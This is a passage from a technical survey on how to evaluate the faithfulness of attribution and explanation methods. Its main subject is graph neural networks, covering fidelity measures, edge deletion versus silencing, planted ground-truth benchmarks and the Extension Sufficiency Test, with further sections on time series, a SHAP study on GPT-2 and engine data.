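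Papers also use these names differently. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, call Fid+ "sufficiency", which most papers use for Fid−. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fid+ as adding features back to an empty input and Fid− as removing edges in order of importance, which are insertion and deletion curves. Amara and colleagues use the probability of the true class instead of the predicted one. Readers therefore need to check the formulas before comparing published values.

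Both measures also tend to favour large explanations. If the explanation is the whole graph, Fid− is zero. *Zorro* (2021) adds that the whole graph gets the maximum Fid+, although this may not hold when some edges count against the prediction. In the example above, removing all three edges leaves a probability of 0.5 and a Fid+ of only 0.23. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* recommends comparing explanations of equal size. On BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each contain either a house shape or a five-node cycle, selecting 30% of each graph gave a Fid+ of 0.49 for random edges and 0.86 for the best method. The high score for random edges suggests that removing almost any 30% of these graphs disrupts the network's predictions.

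### How GNNExplainer learns a mask

On the same graphs, GNNExplainer had a Fid+ of 0.50, barely above random. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, proposed this method to find a small subgraph that preserves a prediction. It gives each edge a trainable number, and a sigmoid turns these numbers into a mask of values between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask while the network's own weights stay fixed, minimising

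$$-\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \text{penalties}.$$

Here $A$ is the table of edges, $M$ holds the trainable numbers, $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, $X$ holds the node features and $y$ is the predicted class. One penalty grows with the mask's size, and another pushes its values towards 0 or 1. Finally, a threshold removes edges with low values. The method can learn a mask over node features in the same way.

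*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this objective captures only sufficiency. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction, the size penalty favors a mask that drops one of them. The remaining edge is sufficient, but its Fid+ is close to zero because the other edge is enough for the prediction without it.

The objective can also reward leaving out contrary evidence. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* analyses the case where the neighbours' contributions add up. Without penalties, the best mask then keeps exactly the edges whose gradient times input is positive. For the messages of 2, 1 and −2, this mask keeps the first two edges, the explanation with a Fid− of −0.22.

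In deeper networks, the objective can have many local optima, so the result can depend on the mask's random starting values. Ying and colleagues report that the method often finds good local optima in practice.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish two operations that are both called removal. Deleting an edge takes it out of the graph, and the network recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, such as how many neighbours a node has. Silencing leaves the edge in the graph but sets its message to zero.

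Suppose a node averages the messages 3, 6 and 9 from its three neighbours, so each message has a weight of 1/3. A tester removes the edges that carry the 3 and the 6.

| | Weight of the surviving message | Value the node receives |
|---|---|---|
| All three edges present | 1/3 | 6 |
| Two edges deleted | 1 | 9 |
| Two edges silenced | 1/3 | 3 |

Deleting the two edges leaves the node with one neighbour, so the average is that neighbour's message. If the edges are silenced instead, the node still divides by three. If the average is also the network's output, deleting the edges raises the output by 3 and silencing them lowers it by 3. A tester would conclude that the edges had been lowering the output in the first case and raising it in the second.

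The removed messages contribute nothing in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the surviving ones. For a layer that adds up weighted messages, and with the same incoming node vectors, it is

$$\Delta = \sum_{\text{surviving edges}} (\text{new weight} - \text{old weight}) \times \text{message}.$$

In the example this is $(1 - 1/3) \times 9 = 6$, the gap between 9 and 3.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and silencing always give the same output if the final prediction depends only on the node vectors and every layer meets two conditions: adding a zero message never changes the combined message, and the weight of a message does not depend on which other edges exist. Under these conditions, all the node vectors are the same under deletion and silencing after the first layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer. GIN, the network that PolyGIN adapts, meets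 both layer conditions because each node adds up its neighbours' messages with a weight of 1 each.

Two other common architectures break the second condition. A graph convolutional network (GCN) divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' neighbour counts, where each node also counts itself. Deleting an edge lowers two of these counts, which increases the weight of other messages. GATv2, a graph attention network, computes weights that add up to 1 over each node's neighbours. If three neighbours have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4, while silencing it leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2. On one small graph with untrained networks, the raw class scores after deleting and after silencing differed by at most 0.605 for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, and did not differ for GIN.

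These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because changes in the remaining messages can cancel, so a large change in the weights may not produce a large change in the output.

Whether to delete or silence part of a graph depends on the question. A chemist can delete a bond to test whether a prediction would hold without it, although the resulting molecule may be chemically impossible. Silencing suits questions about how information moves through the network, but it can also create internal states that never occurred in training.

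The choice of how to remove part of a graph also has to be made both when computing an explanation and when testing it. The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, weakens messages by applying its mask after the network has computed their weights. A user who then tests the explanation by deleting edges is using a different operation from the one used to compute it.

### Testing each ranking both ways

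To measure how much this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges. Both put a gate on every edge, open all the gates gradually from 0 to 1, and average the gradient of the output with respect to each gate. The deletion version applies the gate before the network computes the message weights, so a partly closed gate also affects other edges. The silencing version applies it afterwards. They then tested the edge rankings from both versions by deleting edges and by silencing them.

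The experiment used nine graph classification data sets, four artificial and five real, with the real ones including molecules and online discussions. Each combination of data set and architecture had 40 trained networks, ten random seeds for each depth of two, three, four and five layers. Up to 50 test graphs were explained for each network. The test removed the top-ranked 10% to 50% of edges in steps of 10% and measured the area under the curve of the fall in the predicted class's raw score. A larger area means that the score fell further or sooner.

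All nine data sets with GIN served as controls. For these, deletion and silencing agreed to within 0.00001, which is rounding error. Eleven of the GCN and GATv2 combinations had networks accurate enough to analyse. In nine of them, each ranking had the larger area when evaluated with the operation used to build it. The table shows two of the nine and both exceptions.

| Data set and network | Lead of the deletion ranking, tested by deletion | Lead of the silencing ranking, tested by silencing |
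|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| BACE (molecules), GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

Occlusion had the same kind of advantage on time series when the test replaced readings with zeros, which is also how the occlusion map was made. A larger area here is therefore weak evidence that one ranking explains the network better than the other. The result does show that which of two explanation methods scores higher can depend on how the test removes edges, even if the network, graphs and rankings stay the same.

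The exceptions depended on other details of the test. For BA-2Motifs, when Di Mauro and colleagues measured the fall in probability instead of the raw score, each ranking did better under its own operation. They had also treated the two directions of an edge as separate items, so a test could remove the message from one atom to another but keep the reverse message. When they grouped the two directions, the pattern held in all 11 combinations. The evidence is narrower for attention networks than for GCNs, because only three of the 11 combinations used GATv2, all on molecules.

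The results for GNNExplainer were less regular. Di Mauro and colleagues trained one mask that acted before the weights were computed and another that acted on the messages, as in PyTorch Geometric. Each mask did better under its own operation in only four of the 11 combinations. When they tested the PyTorch Geometric ranking under both operations, the areas clearly differed in seven combinations. Silencing gave the larger area in five and deletion in two.

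These results describe particular runs of GNNExplainer, because restarting it on the same graph often produced a very different ranking. The main experiment used five restarts of 100 training steps each. In a separate trial of up to 1,600 steps, the rankings still differed substantially between restarts. A single run gives only one of several possible explanations, so it seems worth running the method several times and checking which edges recur.

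### Graphs unlike the training data

Both operations can also cause distribution shift, which is extreme when only the explanation is kept. In MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, a standard explanation is a nitro group, which has just two bonds. A network trained on whole molecules was probably never given a graph that small. Amara and colleagues found that a network's internal representations of fragments from toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The network may then classify a fragment as non-toxic because the fragment is unfamiliar, even if it was the reason for the original prediction. Proszewska and Siddharth list 16 earlier papers that measure sufficiency as they define it, and mark 14 of them as not accounting for distribution shift.

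GInX-Eval, by Amara and colleagues, adapts ROAR (remove and retrain) to edges, but it fine-tunes the existing network instead of training a new one. It removes increasing shares of the top-ranked edges, from 10% upwards, and computes a score for each share. The score is 1 minus the accuracy on the altered test graphs, so a higher score means that the removed edges carried more information.

One test of fine-tuning used artificial graphs whose class depended on whether they contained houses or grids. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when the irrelevant edges were removed first. With fine-tuning, removing the irrelevant edges first left accuracy unchanged, while removing the houses and grids first reduced it sharply. So fine-tuning corrected for the distribution shift in this case.

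They then concluded that Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion were no better than random at finding informative edges, while GNNExplainer did well. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* had earlier reported the reverse on BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood. Grad-CAM had a Fid+ of 0.20, while GNNExplainer had 0.11, slightly below the 0.12 for random edges.

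But the comparison with random edges is hard to interpret. On every data set with known answers except one, removing random edges hurt accuracy about as much as removing the correct ones, so the test gives only weak evidence that Grad-CAM is uninformative. Redundancy is one likely cause, since a fine-tuned network on MUTAG was still 85% accurate after a random half of the edges were removed. GInX-Eval also has the general weakness of retraining, since the fine-tuned network may use edges that the original ignored. Amara and colleagues recommend it for checking other measures, not for routine use, because it needs a new round of training for each share of edges removed.

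GInX-Eval also has a version in which the tester keeps every edge but sets the weights of the selected ones to zero. Accuracy then fell only about a tenth as much as when the edges were deleted. A zero weight does not always stop an edge from carrying information. In the GIN variant that Amara and colleagues describe, the network transforms the edge weight and adds it to the neighbour's vector, so the vector still gets through when the weight is zero. Studies that "masked" edges by zeroing their weights may therefore have left most of the edges' information in place.

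*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) avoids retraining by changing less of the graph at a time. Its version of Fid+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability 0.1, instead of removing them all. Its version of Fid− keeps the whole explanation and removes each of the other edges with probability 0.1. Most of the test graphs therefore stay close to the original. Both measures average the results of 50 repetitions.

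To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues took the known explanations of four data sets and made them progressively worse by dropping correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good version of Fid+ should fall as errors increase, giving a rank correlation of −1. For a GCN on MUTAG, the correlation was −0.19 with ordinary Fid+ and −1.00 with the robust version. On Tree-Cycles, an artificial data set, the correlations were 0.23 and −0.99. But for GIN on Tree-Grid, another artificial set, both versions had a correlation of 1.00, so worse explanations always scored higher. They suggest that GIN had not learned that task well enough to generalise.

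Removing so little at a time makes redundant edges hard to detect. Suppose an explanation has two edges and either is enough for the prediction. The robust test removes neither edge 81% of the time and exactly one 18% of the time, and the output stays the same in both cases. Only the remaining 1% of trials remove both edges and show that the prediction depends on keeping at least one. There is a 61% chance that none of 50 trials removes both. Ordinary Fid+ removes both edges immediately, but causes a larger distribution shift. The same research group later combined partial removal with fine-tuning in F-Fidelity.

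Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train new networks to depend less on the nodes that an explanation marks as irrelevant. The explanation scores well if the new network does better than an ordinary one on graphs unlike the training data. This score may help a biologist find the real cause of a molecule's properties. But if the original network relied on a misleading cue, a faithful explanation would highlight that cue and should score badly.

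### Choosing a measure can choose the result

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, put these measures into a common form. Each is the average change in the output when the graph is changed in some permitted way. Sufficiency is measured by changing the part outside the explanation, and necessity by changing the explanation itself. Measures also differ in which changes they permit and in how they measure the output. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, depending on the network and the graph, the same explanation can score as differently under two sets of permitted changes as the scale allows.

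They also compared three networks that produce their own explanations, on artificial graphs called Motif2. One test of sufficiency could remove random edges or replace everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph. The other only removed a fixed number of edges. On graphs like those in training, a network called LECI scored 81 on the first test and GSAT scored 78. On the second, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. These gaps are about the size of the variation between training runs, so the change in ranking is weaker evidence than the proof. GSAT's rise from 78 to 84 is clearer, since its scores varied by only one or two points.

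A simpler example shows that some measures don't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. Suppose each node in a line passes messages to the next, and a one-layer network predicts the class of the last node. Only the final edge can affect this prediction. One explanation contains just that edge, while another contains it and nine irrelevant edges. Removing either explanation cuts off the last node's only neighbour, so Fid+ is the same for both. The robust version also scores them equally, because it removes the final edge with a probability of 0.1 in both cases. The experiment on robust fidelity would not have made this problem with the measures obvious, because it kept the share of added wrong edges fixed within each correlation.

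Azzolin and colleagues propose removing a fixed number of edges from the explanation, chosen in proportion to the average graph size in the data set. If that number is one, the test always removes the relevant edge from the short explanation, but only one time in ten from the padded one. They tried this on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, with scores scaled so that higher is better. When the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the robust version of Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21. The new measure penalised the larger explanation, falling from 54 to 34.

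A perfect score is not always a sensible goal. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no permitted change outside it affects the output and every permitted change inside it does. A network is injective if it never gives two different neighbourhoods the same vector. GIN is designed to have this property because it helps a network tell graphs apart. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for an injective network that classifies whole graphs, the only strictly faithful explanation is the entire graph, as long as the permitted changes don't add anything new. The explanation is therefore the same for any weights that keep the network injective.

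## Do the tests agree when the right answer is known?

Removal tests are hard to judge because nobody knows which inputs a trained network used, and therefore which attribution map is correct. Researchers can get closer to knowing by creating data in which a few chosen inputs determine the label. They then train a network on the data and check whether its attribution maps highlight those inputs. With this planted ground truth, they can score every map without altering the input. They can also use it to check removal tests, since two good measures of faithfulness should mostly prefer the same maps.

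### A pattern at a known place

Ismail and colleagues planted blocks of informative readings in their 2020 benchmark, and many researchers have since written their own data generators. Baer (2026) offers a shared Python package, *xaitimesynth*, for generating such data. Each signal is $x = n + f$, where $n$ is a background such as random noise and $f$ is a pattern that differs between the classes and is zero outside a chosen window. The package stores the window's position with each signal. In Baer's example, signals have 100 time steps. One class contains a smooth pulse and the other a short oscillation. Each pattern is 30 steps long and placed at random, so a network cannot use its position to identify the class.

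The package includes several ways of scoring a map against the window, and they can give different results. Suppose a signal has ten readings and the pattern covers readings 4 to 6. A map gives a score of 1 to reading 4, 5 to reading 5, 4 to reading 9, and 0 to the rest. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside the window, which is 0.6. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the top-scoring readings that fall inside the window, counting as many readings as the window contains. The top three here are readings 5, 9 and 4, so the result is two thirds. The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring reading is inside the window, so the map passes. A map that highlighted only reading 5 would get a perfect mass accuracy and pass the pointing game, even if the network used the whole pattern.

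### Chemical groups in a molecule

Graphs suit this approach because a program can find a given subgraph in any molecule. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, used tasks such as deciding whether a molecule contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. The correct map highlights the atoms of both groups.

The data set has 1,200 molecules for each of the four combinations: both groups, only fluoride, only carbonyl, and neither. A network that detected only fluoride would misclassify the quarter of the molecules that have fluoride without carbonyl, so it could not exceed 75% accuracy. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried 195 configurations of each type of network and analysed the top tenth, which all scored above 95%. These networks must have used some evidence of both groups, though not necessarily every atom in each group.

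They scored the maps by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the planted groups scores higher than one from the rest of the molecule, where chance is 0.5. If a group occurs twice, a map may highlight either copy or both. IG and class activation mapping (CAM) scored best. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, multiplies each node's final vector by the output weights, so it needs a network that pools the nodes just before the output. The method they call GradCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which makes it closer to HiResCAM than to the averaged version. Maps from untrained networks scored at chance, so a method could not do well here by copying the input.

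They also observed that the maps became less accurate late in training, even when the networks were not overfitting. Either the maps became less faithful or the networks began using other evidence, and comparing the maps with the planted groups cannot show which.

They also tested the maps on networks they deliberately trained badly. In one experiment, they shuffled a growing share of the training labels, expecting a faithful map to highlight the planted group less clearly as the network got worse at finding it. CAM followed the network's accuracy most closely. In another, the label depended on one chemical group, but a second group appeared alongside it in more and more of the positive training examples. They expected a faithful map to highlight both groups as this link grew stronger. However, a network can exploit the link by detecting only the second group, in which case a faithful map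 would highlight that group alone and score lower.

### The network may take another route

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raise this problem as a general objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. An attribution map is supposed to describe the network, which need not have used the edges planted when the data were made.

Each graph in the BA-2Motifs data set contains either a house shape or a five-node cycle. A network can classify them perfectly by detecting houses and answering "cycle" whenever it finds none, in which case a faithful map for a cycle graph need not highlight the cycle. The network may not need the whole house either, which is a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that, for several types of node in a related data set, the square or the triangle predicted the label nearly as well as the full house.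 A map that highlighted only the triangle could then be faithful and still score lower for missing the other nodes.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) raises the same objection and adds two others. A network may be a weak predictor that has not learned the planted rule. A benchmark may be so easy that a trivial explanation, such as random edges, recovers the planted answer. The eight explanation methods tested on the paper's own data failed on graphs whose planted explanation was large.

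Faber and colleagues' main safeguard is to design tasks that a network cannot solve without the planted evidence. They built three, which their code calls infection, community and saturation. In the infection task, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node. If only one shortest path connects the two, an accurate network has to use information that travels along it. The objections also imply that a tester should explain only accurate networks, leave out classes that the network can predict by default, and check that trivial explanations score badly.

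*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* instead suggests searching for the smallest motif that a specific network needs, and using that as the correct answer for that network. But the search has to run the network on motifs cut out of their graphs, so distribution shift can affect the answer just as it affects a removal test.

### Weights set by hand

Another solution is to skip training. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) chose the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each network detects one chemical pattern. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules. Since the decision rule is known, a wrong map cannot result from a shortcut learned in training.

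Matuszek and colleagues tested each network with two output formulas that lead to the same decisions. The first returns the strongest match found at any atom, which can be a large number. The second combines all the atoms and returns either 0 or 1 for a real molecule. With the first formula, IG ranked every atom of the pattern above every other atom in all the test molecules for only one of the 14 networks. With the second, it did so for 11. Plain gradients did well with the first formula but far worse with the second, whose output is flat around real molecules.

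The remaining errors of IG are instructive. In one molecule, a carbon atom outside the pattern scored higher than some atoms that belonged to it, even though fading that carbon in or out had no effect on the output. A two-input function shows how this can happen:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min\big(1,\ x_1(1 + x_2)\big).$$

Real inputs to these networks are always 0 or 1, so the output always equals $x_1$ and the second input makes no difference. But IG moves both inputs from 0 to 1 together, and the second input raises the output until both reach about 0.62, where the output reaches its limit. At $(1, 1)$, IG therefore gives the first input 0.81 and the second 0.19. Both integrals are correct, but they cover inputs between 0 and 1, which would represent partly present atoms that no molecule contains. The Shapley value with the same baseline uses only zeros and ones, and gives the second input 0. For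 one of the 14 patterns, IG's ranking was imperfect in about 15% of molecules.

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer mostly did no better than chance on these networks. PGExplainer trains a second network to score each edge from the vectors of the nodes at its ends. In many of the hand-made networks, those vectors are zero in the last layer for relevant and irrelevant nodes alike, so they give PGExplainer little information for scoring edges. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the methods. Their networks are unusual, and the failures show how a method can go wrong but not how often it does in trained networks.

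### Deletion scores and planted answers

If planted answers are imperfect but useful, they should at least broadly agree with deletion tests. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compared the two on eight artificial data sets. Each signal had 150 readings of random noise plus one pattern: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In half the data sets, the pattern was twice as strong in one class as in the other, and in the rest it was twice as long.

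Baer and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and made maps with gradients, IG and occlusion. Their location score starts from the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top-ranked readings lie in the planted window. They rescale it by the share $p$ of readings inside the window:

$$\text{location score} = \frac{\text{area} - p}{1 - p}.$$

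A random map therefore scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For deletion, they used the degradation score, which compares deleting the most relevant readings first with deleting the least relevant first. They replaced readings with zeros or noise and stopped after deleting as many readings as the pattern contained.

The two scores were usually higher for opposite classes. The location score was higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight data sets, while the deletion score was higher for the other class in six. The average rank correlation between the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across data sets and classes.

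The detailed results suggest that much of this conflict came from one network. The table shows the occlusion maps for the data set with weak and strong sine waves, where the deletion test replaced deleted values with zeros.

| Network | Location score, weak wave | Location score, strong wave | Deletion score, weak wave | Deletion score, strong wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |
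| InceptionTime | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.417 | 0.428 |

With ResNet, the maps for strong waves look more than twice as good as those for weaker waves when judged by location, but less than half as good when judged by deletion. With InceptionTime, the deletion scores for the two barely differ. When the level shifts were left out and scores were averaged over the three attribution methods and both replacement values, ResNet's deletion scores were better for the weaker or shorter pattern in all six remaining data sets. InceptionTime's were better for the stronger or longer pattern in four of the six, in agreement with the location score. Because the conflict between the two tests depends so much on the network, it is probably not a fixed property of the tests.

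The location score can also mislead. Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks may detect a level shift by its edges, where the signal jumps. If a network used only three readings at each end of a 60-reading shift, a faithful map would cover only a tenth of the planted window.

The networks may also have used readings outside the window. Baer and colleagues standardise the signals before training. If they did this one signal at a time, as their description suggests, the background values depend on the pattern. For example, the level shifts of height 1 and height 2 each cover 60 of the 150 readings. Subtracting each signal's average and dividing by its standard deviation moves the background to about −0.36 in the first class and −0.57 in the second, and changes the spread of the background noise to about 0.90 and 0.71. A network could therefore get some information about the class from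 the 90 readings outside the window, and a faithful map would show that. In a later description of *xaitimesynth*, Baer warns about shortcuts of this general kind, in which the signals of the two classes differ in their overall statistics.

The disagreement undermines the common assumption that a map with a good deletion score highlights the informative part of the signal, but it does not show which test is wrong.

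On graphs, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found much better agreement. It combined necessity and sufficiency into one score, which was highly correlated with scores based on planted answers on three data sets. The paper uses this result to justify comparing explanation methods by their performance on a whole data set. Baer and colleagues correlated scores for individual signals, which is a harder test because two measures can agree on which method is better on average and still disagree about many individual maps.

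### An explanation that only passes on the answer

Self-explainable graph networks produce an explanation as part of each prediction. An extractor selects a subgraph, which serves as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. Despite this design, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* that the explanation can be completely unrelated to the evidence.

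In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide whether there are more blue nodes than red. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node as the explanation if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier has learned to predict "more blue" from the violet node and "not more blue" from the green node.

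This network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation for a mostly blue graph is a single violet node. Every graph contains a violet node, so its presence cannot distinguish the classes. The explanation leaves out the red and blue nodes, which are the real evidence. The extractor uses the violet node only as a code to pass the answer to the classifier. Such explanations can arise in ordinary training, and people can also produce them deliberately.

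These explanations are an unusually clear test of faithfulness measures because the right answer is known. Azzolin and colleagues took three types of self-explainable network known to give unfaithful explanations and recorded how many explanations each measure rejected. The measures included Fid+, which removes the explanation, Fid−, which keeps only the explanation, and Suf, which keeps the explanation but swaps the rest of the graph for part of a different graph. Each range in the table covers the three types of network.

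| Data set | Fid+ | Fid− | Suf | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 15–27% | 12–32% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| Handwritten digits, as graphs | 38–58% | 65–93% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 4–5% | 21–70% | 99% | 94–97% |
| Film reviews, as graphs | 9–44% | 8–51% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

Fid+ does badly because the classifier depends on the code. If a tester removes the violet node, the extractor can no longer pass on "more blue" and the prediction may change. Fid+ then counts the node as necessary. On MUTAG, Fid+ rejected only 4 to 5% of the explanations.

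Fid− can also miss the problem. Suppose the explanation is the green node and the tester removes everything else. The graph now has no red or blue nodes, so blue nodes are not in the majority. The extractor selects the green node again, and the prediction stays the same. Measures that remove only edges cannot detect the problem in this example, because the network's rule ignores edges.

Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which checks every graph between the explanation and the full input:

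$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \,\subseteq\, G' \,\subseteq\, G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big).$$

Here $R$ is the explanation, $G$ is the whole graph, $f$ is the network's prediction and $d$ measures how far two predictions differ. If $R$ contains all the evidence, the prediction should stay the same whatever else the tester removes. EST reports the largest change it finds. Suppose a graph has three blue nodes, two red ones, the green node and the violet node, and the explanation is the violet node. Removing two of the blue nodes leaves more red nodes than blue, so the extractor switches to green and the prediction flips, and one such case is enough to reject the explanation.

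A graph has too many subgraphs to try them all, so the benchmark allowed every measure 50 altered graphs per explanation. This limit is one reason EST rejected only about half of the explanations for the red and blue graphs. If one colour leads by a wide margin, few subgraphs reverse the majority, and 50 attempts may miss them all. With more attempts, the rejection rate rose to about 65%. The film reviews were also difficult, with 49 to 62% rejected. Suf did slightly better than EST on MUTAG, but it rejected almost none of the explanations for the red and blue graphs.

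A high rejection rate does not by itself show that a test is good, because every explanation in this benchmark was unfaithful and a test that rejected everything would score 100%. EST may reject faithful explanations too, since it looks for the largest change in the prediction, and a subgraph may change the prediction just by being unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk, and consider rejecting faithful explanations safer than passing unfaithful ones. However, EST rejected only 2.4% of explanations for one normally trained network that classified digits, and the explanations for that network mostly did cover the digit.

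EST also cannot detect when an explanation includes too much. The same type of network, trained on film reviews, gave entire graphs as its explanations, and EST rejected none of them because there was nothing outside the explanation to remove. A low EST score therefore means the explanation leaves out little of the evidence, but it may still include any amount of irrelevant material.

### Changing activations instead of inputs

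All of these tests change or compare inputs. A tester with full access to a network can also change an activation inside it, run the remaining layers and record the effect on the output. This directly checks any method that scores activations. In the two-channel example used to explain Grad-CAM, it shows that the highest score went to the wrong position, the fourth. Setting the activation there to zero leaves the output at 4, while setting the first channel's activation at the first position to zero lowers the output to 0.

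Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied this kind of check to the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They scored these internal features rather than the words of the input, so the study does not directly test input heatmaps.

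They first trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, to predict from the features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to each classifier's output and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences. For the intervention, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

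Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the measured effect was 0.256 for the linear classifier and 0.279 for the neural one. Both results are unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few features the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.4. SHAP did not predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.054 and −0.157, neither clearly different from zero.

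The result for direction probably has more to do with averaging than with SHAP. For the linear classifier, the average score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the classifier's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the explained sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average over the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same kind of sentence, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling error and could easily have either sign. With a weight of 2 and an average of 0.50 over the explained sentences, a background average of 0.48 gives a score of 0.04, and one of 0.52 gives −0.04. The classifier's raw weights do not contain this difference, and their correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.41.

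Scores for single sentences, which are closer to what a heatmap shows, avoid this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested them by setting features to zero in 100 sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural one. These correlations are weak, but better than the −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores on the same features.

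SHAP explained the small classifiers, while the intervention changed GPT-2. For the linear classifier, the SHAP values are exact, so estimation error cannot account for the weak correlations. They may be weak because the classifier relies on features that GPT-2 makes little use of when it chooses its next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether the scores were informative about the language model itself. A test of whether SHAP was faithful to the classifier would have measured the effect on the classifier's output.

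Their results show that agreement between methods can be misleading evidence of faithfulness. On the neural classifier, the rankings from SHAP, IG and a version of input times gradient correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlations with the measured effects. The three methods explain the same classifier and use the same background sentences, so they can share the same errors.

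Xie and Al-Moubayed also created cases with known answers by adding a short clause with a sentiment word to neutral sentences, or deleting the only sentiment word from others. They then checked whether high SHAP scores picked out the features whose activation had changed. For added words, the AUROC was 0.79. For deleted words, it was 0.52, close to chance, even though GPT-2's preference between the two test words had moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. The result for added words is less impressive because the averaged scores, which rank the features in the same order for every sentence, also reached 0.79.

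## What have these checks found on real sensor data?

Recordings from machines, patients and the atmosphere rarely come with a known correct explanation, so researchers mostly check heatmaps of such data with deletion, randomisation and stability tests. How informative the results are depends on the comparisons these tests include.

### Engines

C-MAPSS is the usual public benchmark for predicting engine life, though its engines are simulated. Nguyen and colleagues set the top-scoring 20% of cells to zero, the training average, in 40 test engines with a single type of fault. They also ran an insertion test, restoring only those cells to an all-zero window.

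| | IG | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network explained | LSTM | LSTM | Transformer |
| Change in predicted life after deleting the top 20% | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles | 12.6 cycles |
| Distance from the original prediction after restoring only the top 20% | 11.7 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 39.1 cycles |
| Rank correlation of maps before and after adding noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rank correlation of maps from two training seeds | 0.63 | 0.56 | Not reported |

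They recommend IG or occlusion for maintenance reports, and attention weights only as a visualisation. The table is weaker evidence against attention than it looks, because the attention weights come from a different network, a transformer that may respond less than the LSTM to any deletion. The attention map also has only one score per cycle, so deleting 20% of a window with 14 sensors and 30 cycles blanks six whole cycles, while IG and occlusion can pick any 84 cells.

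Deleting the same number of cells in random order from each network would help to separate these effects, but the table has no such control. Its other figures still allow a rough comparison with chance. If the cells' contributions added up and all pushed the prediction in the same direction, the deletion and insertion figures would sum to the total effect of blanking the window. The top 20% of cells would then account for 75% of that total with IG, 77% with occlusion and 24% with attention, compared with about 20% for a random 20% of cells. The networks are not linear, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that IG and occlusion do much better than chance and attention only slightly better.

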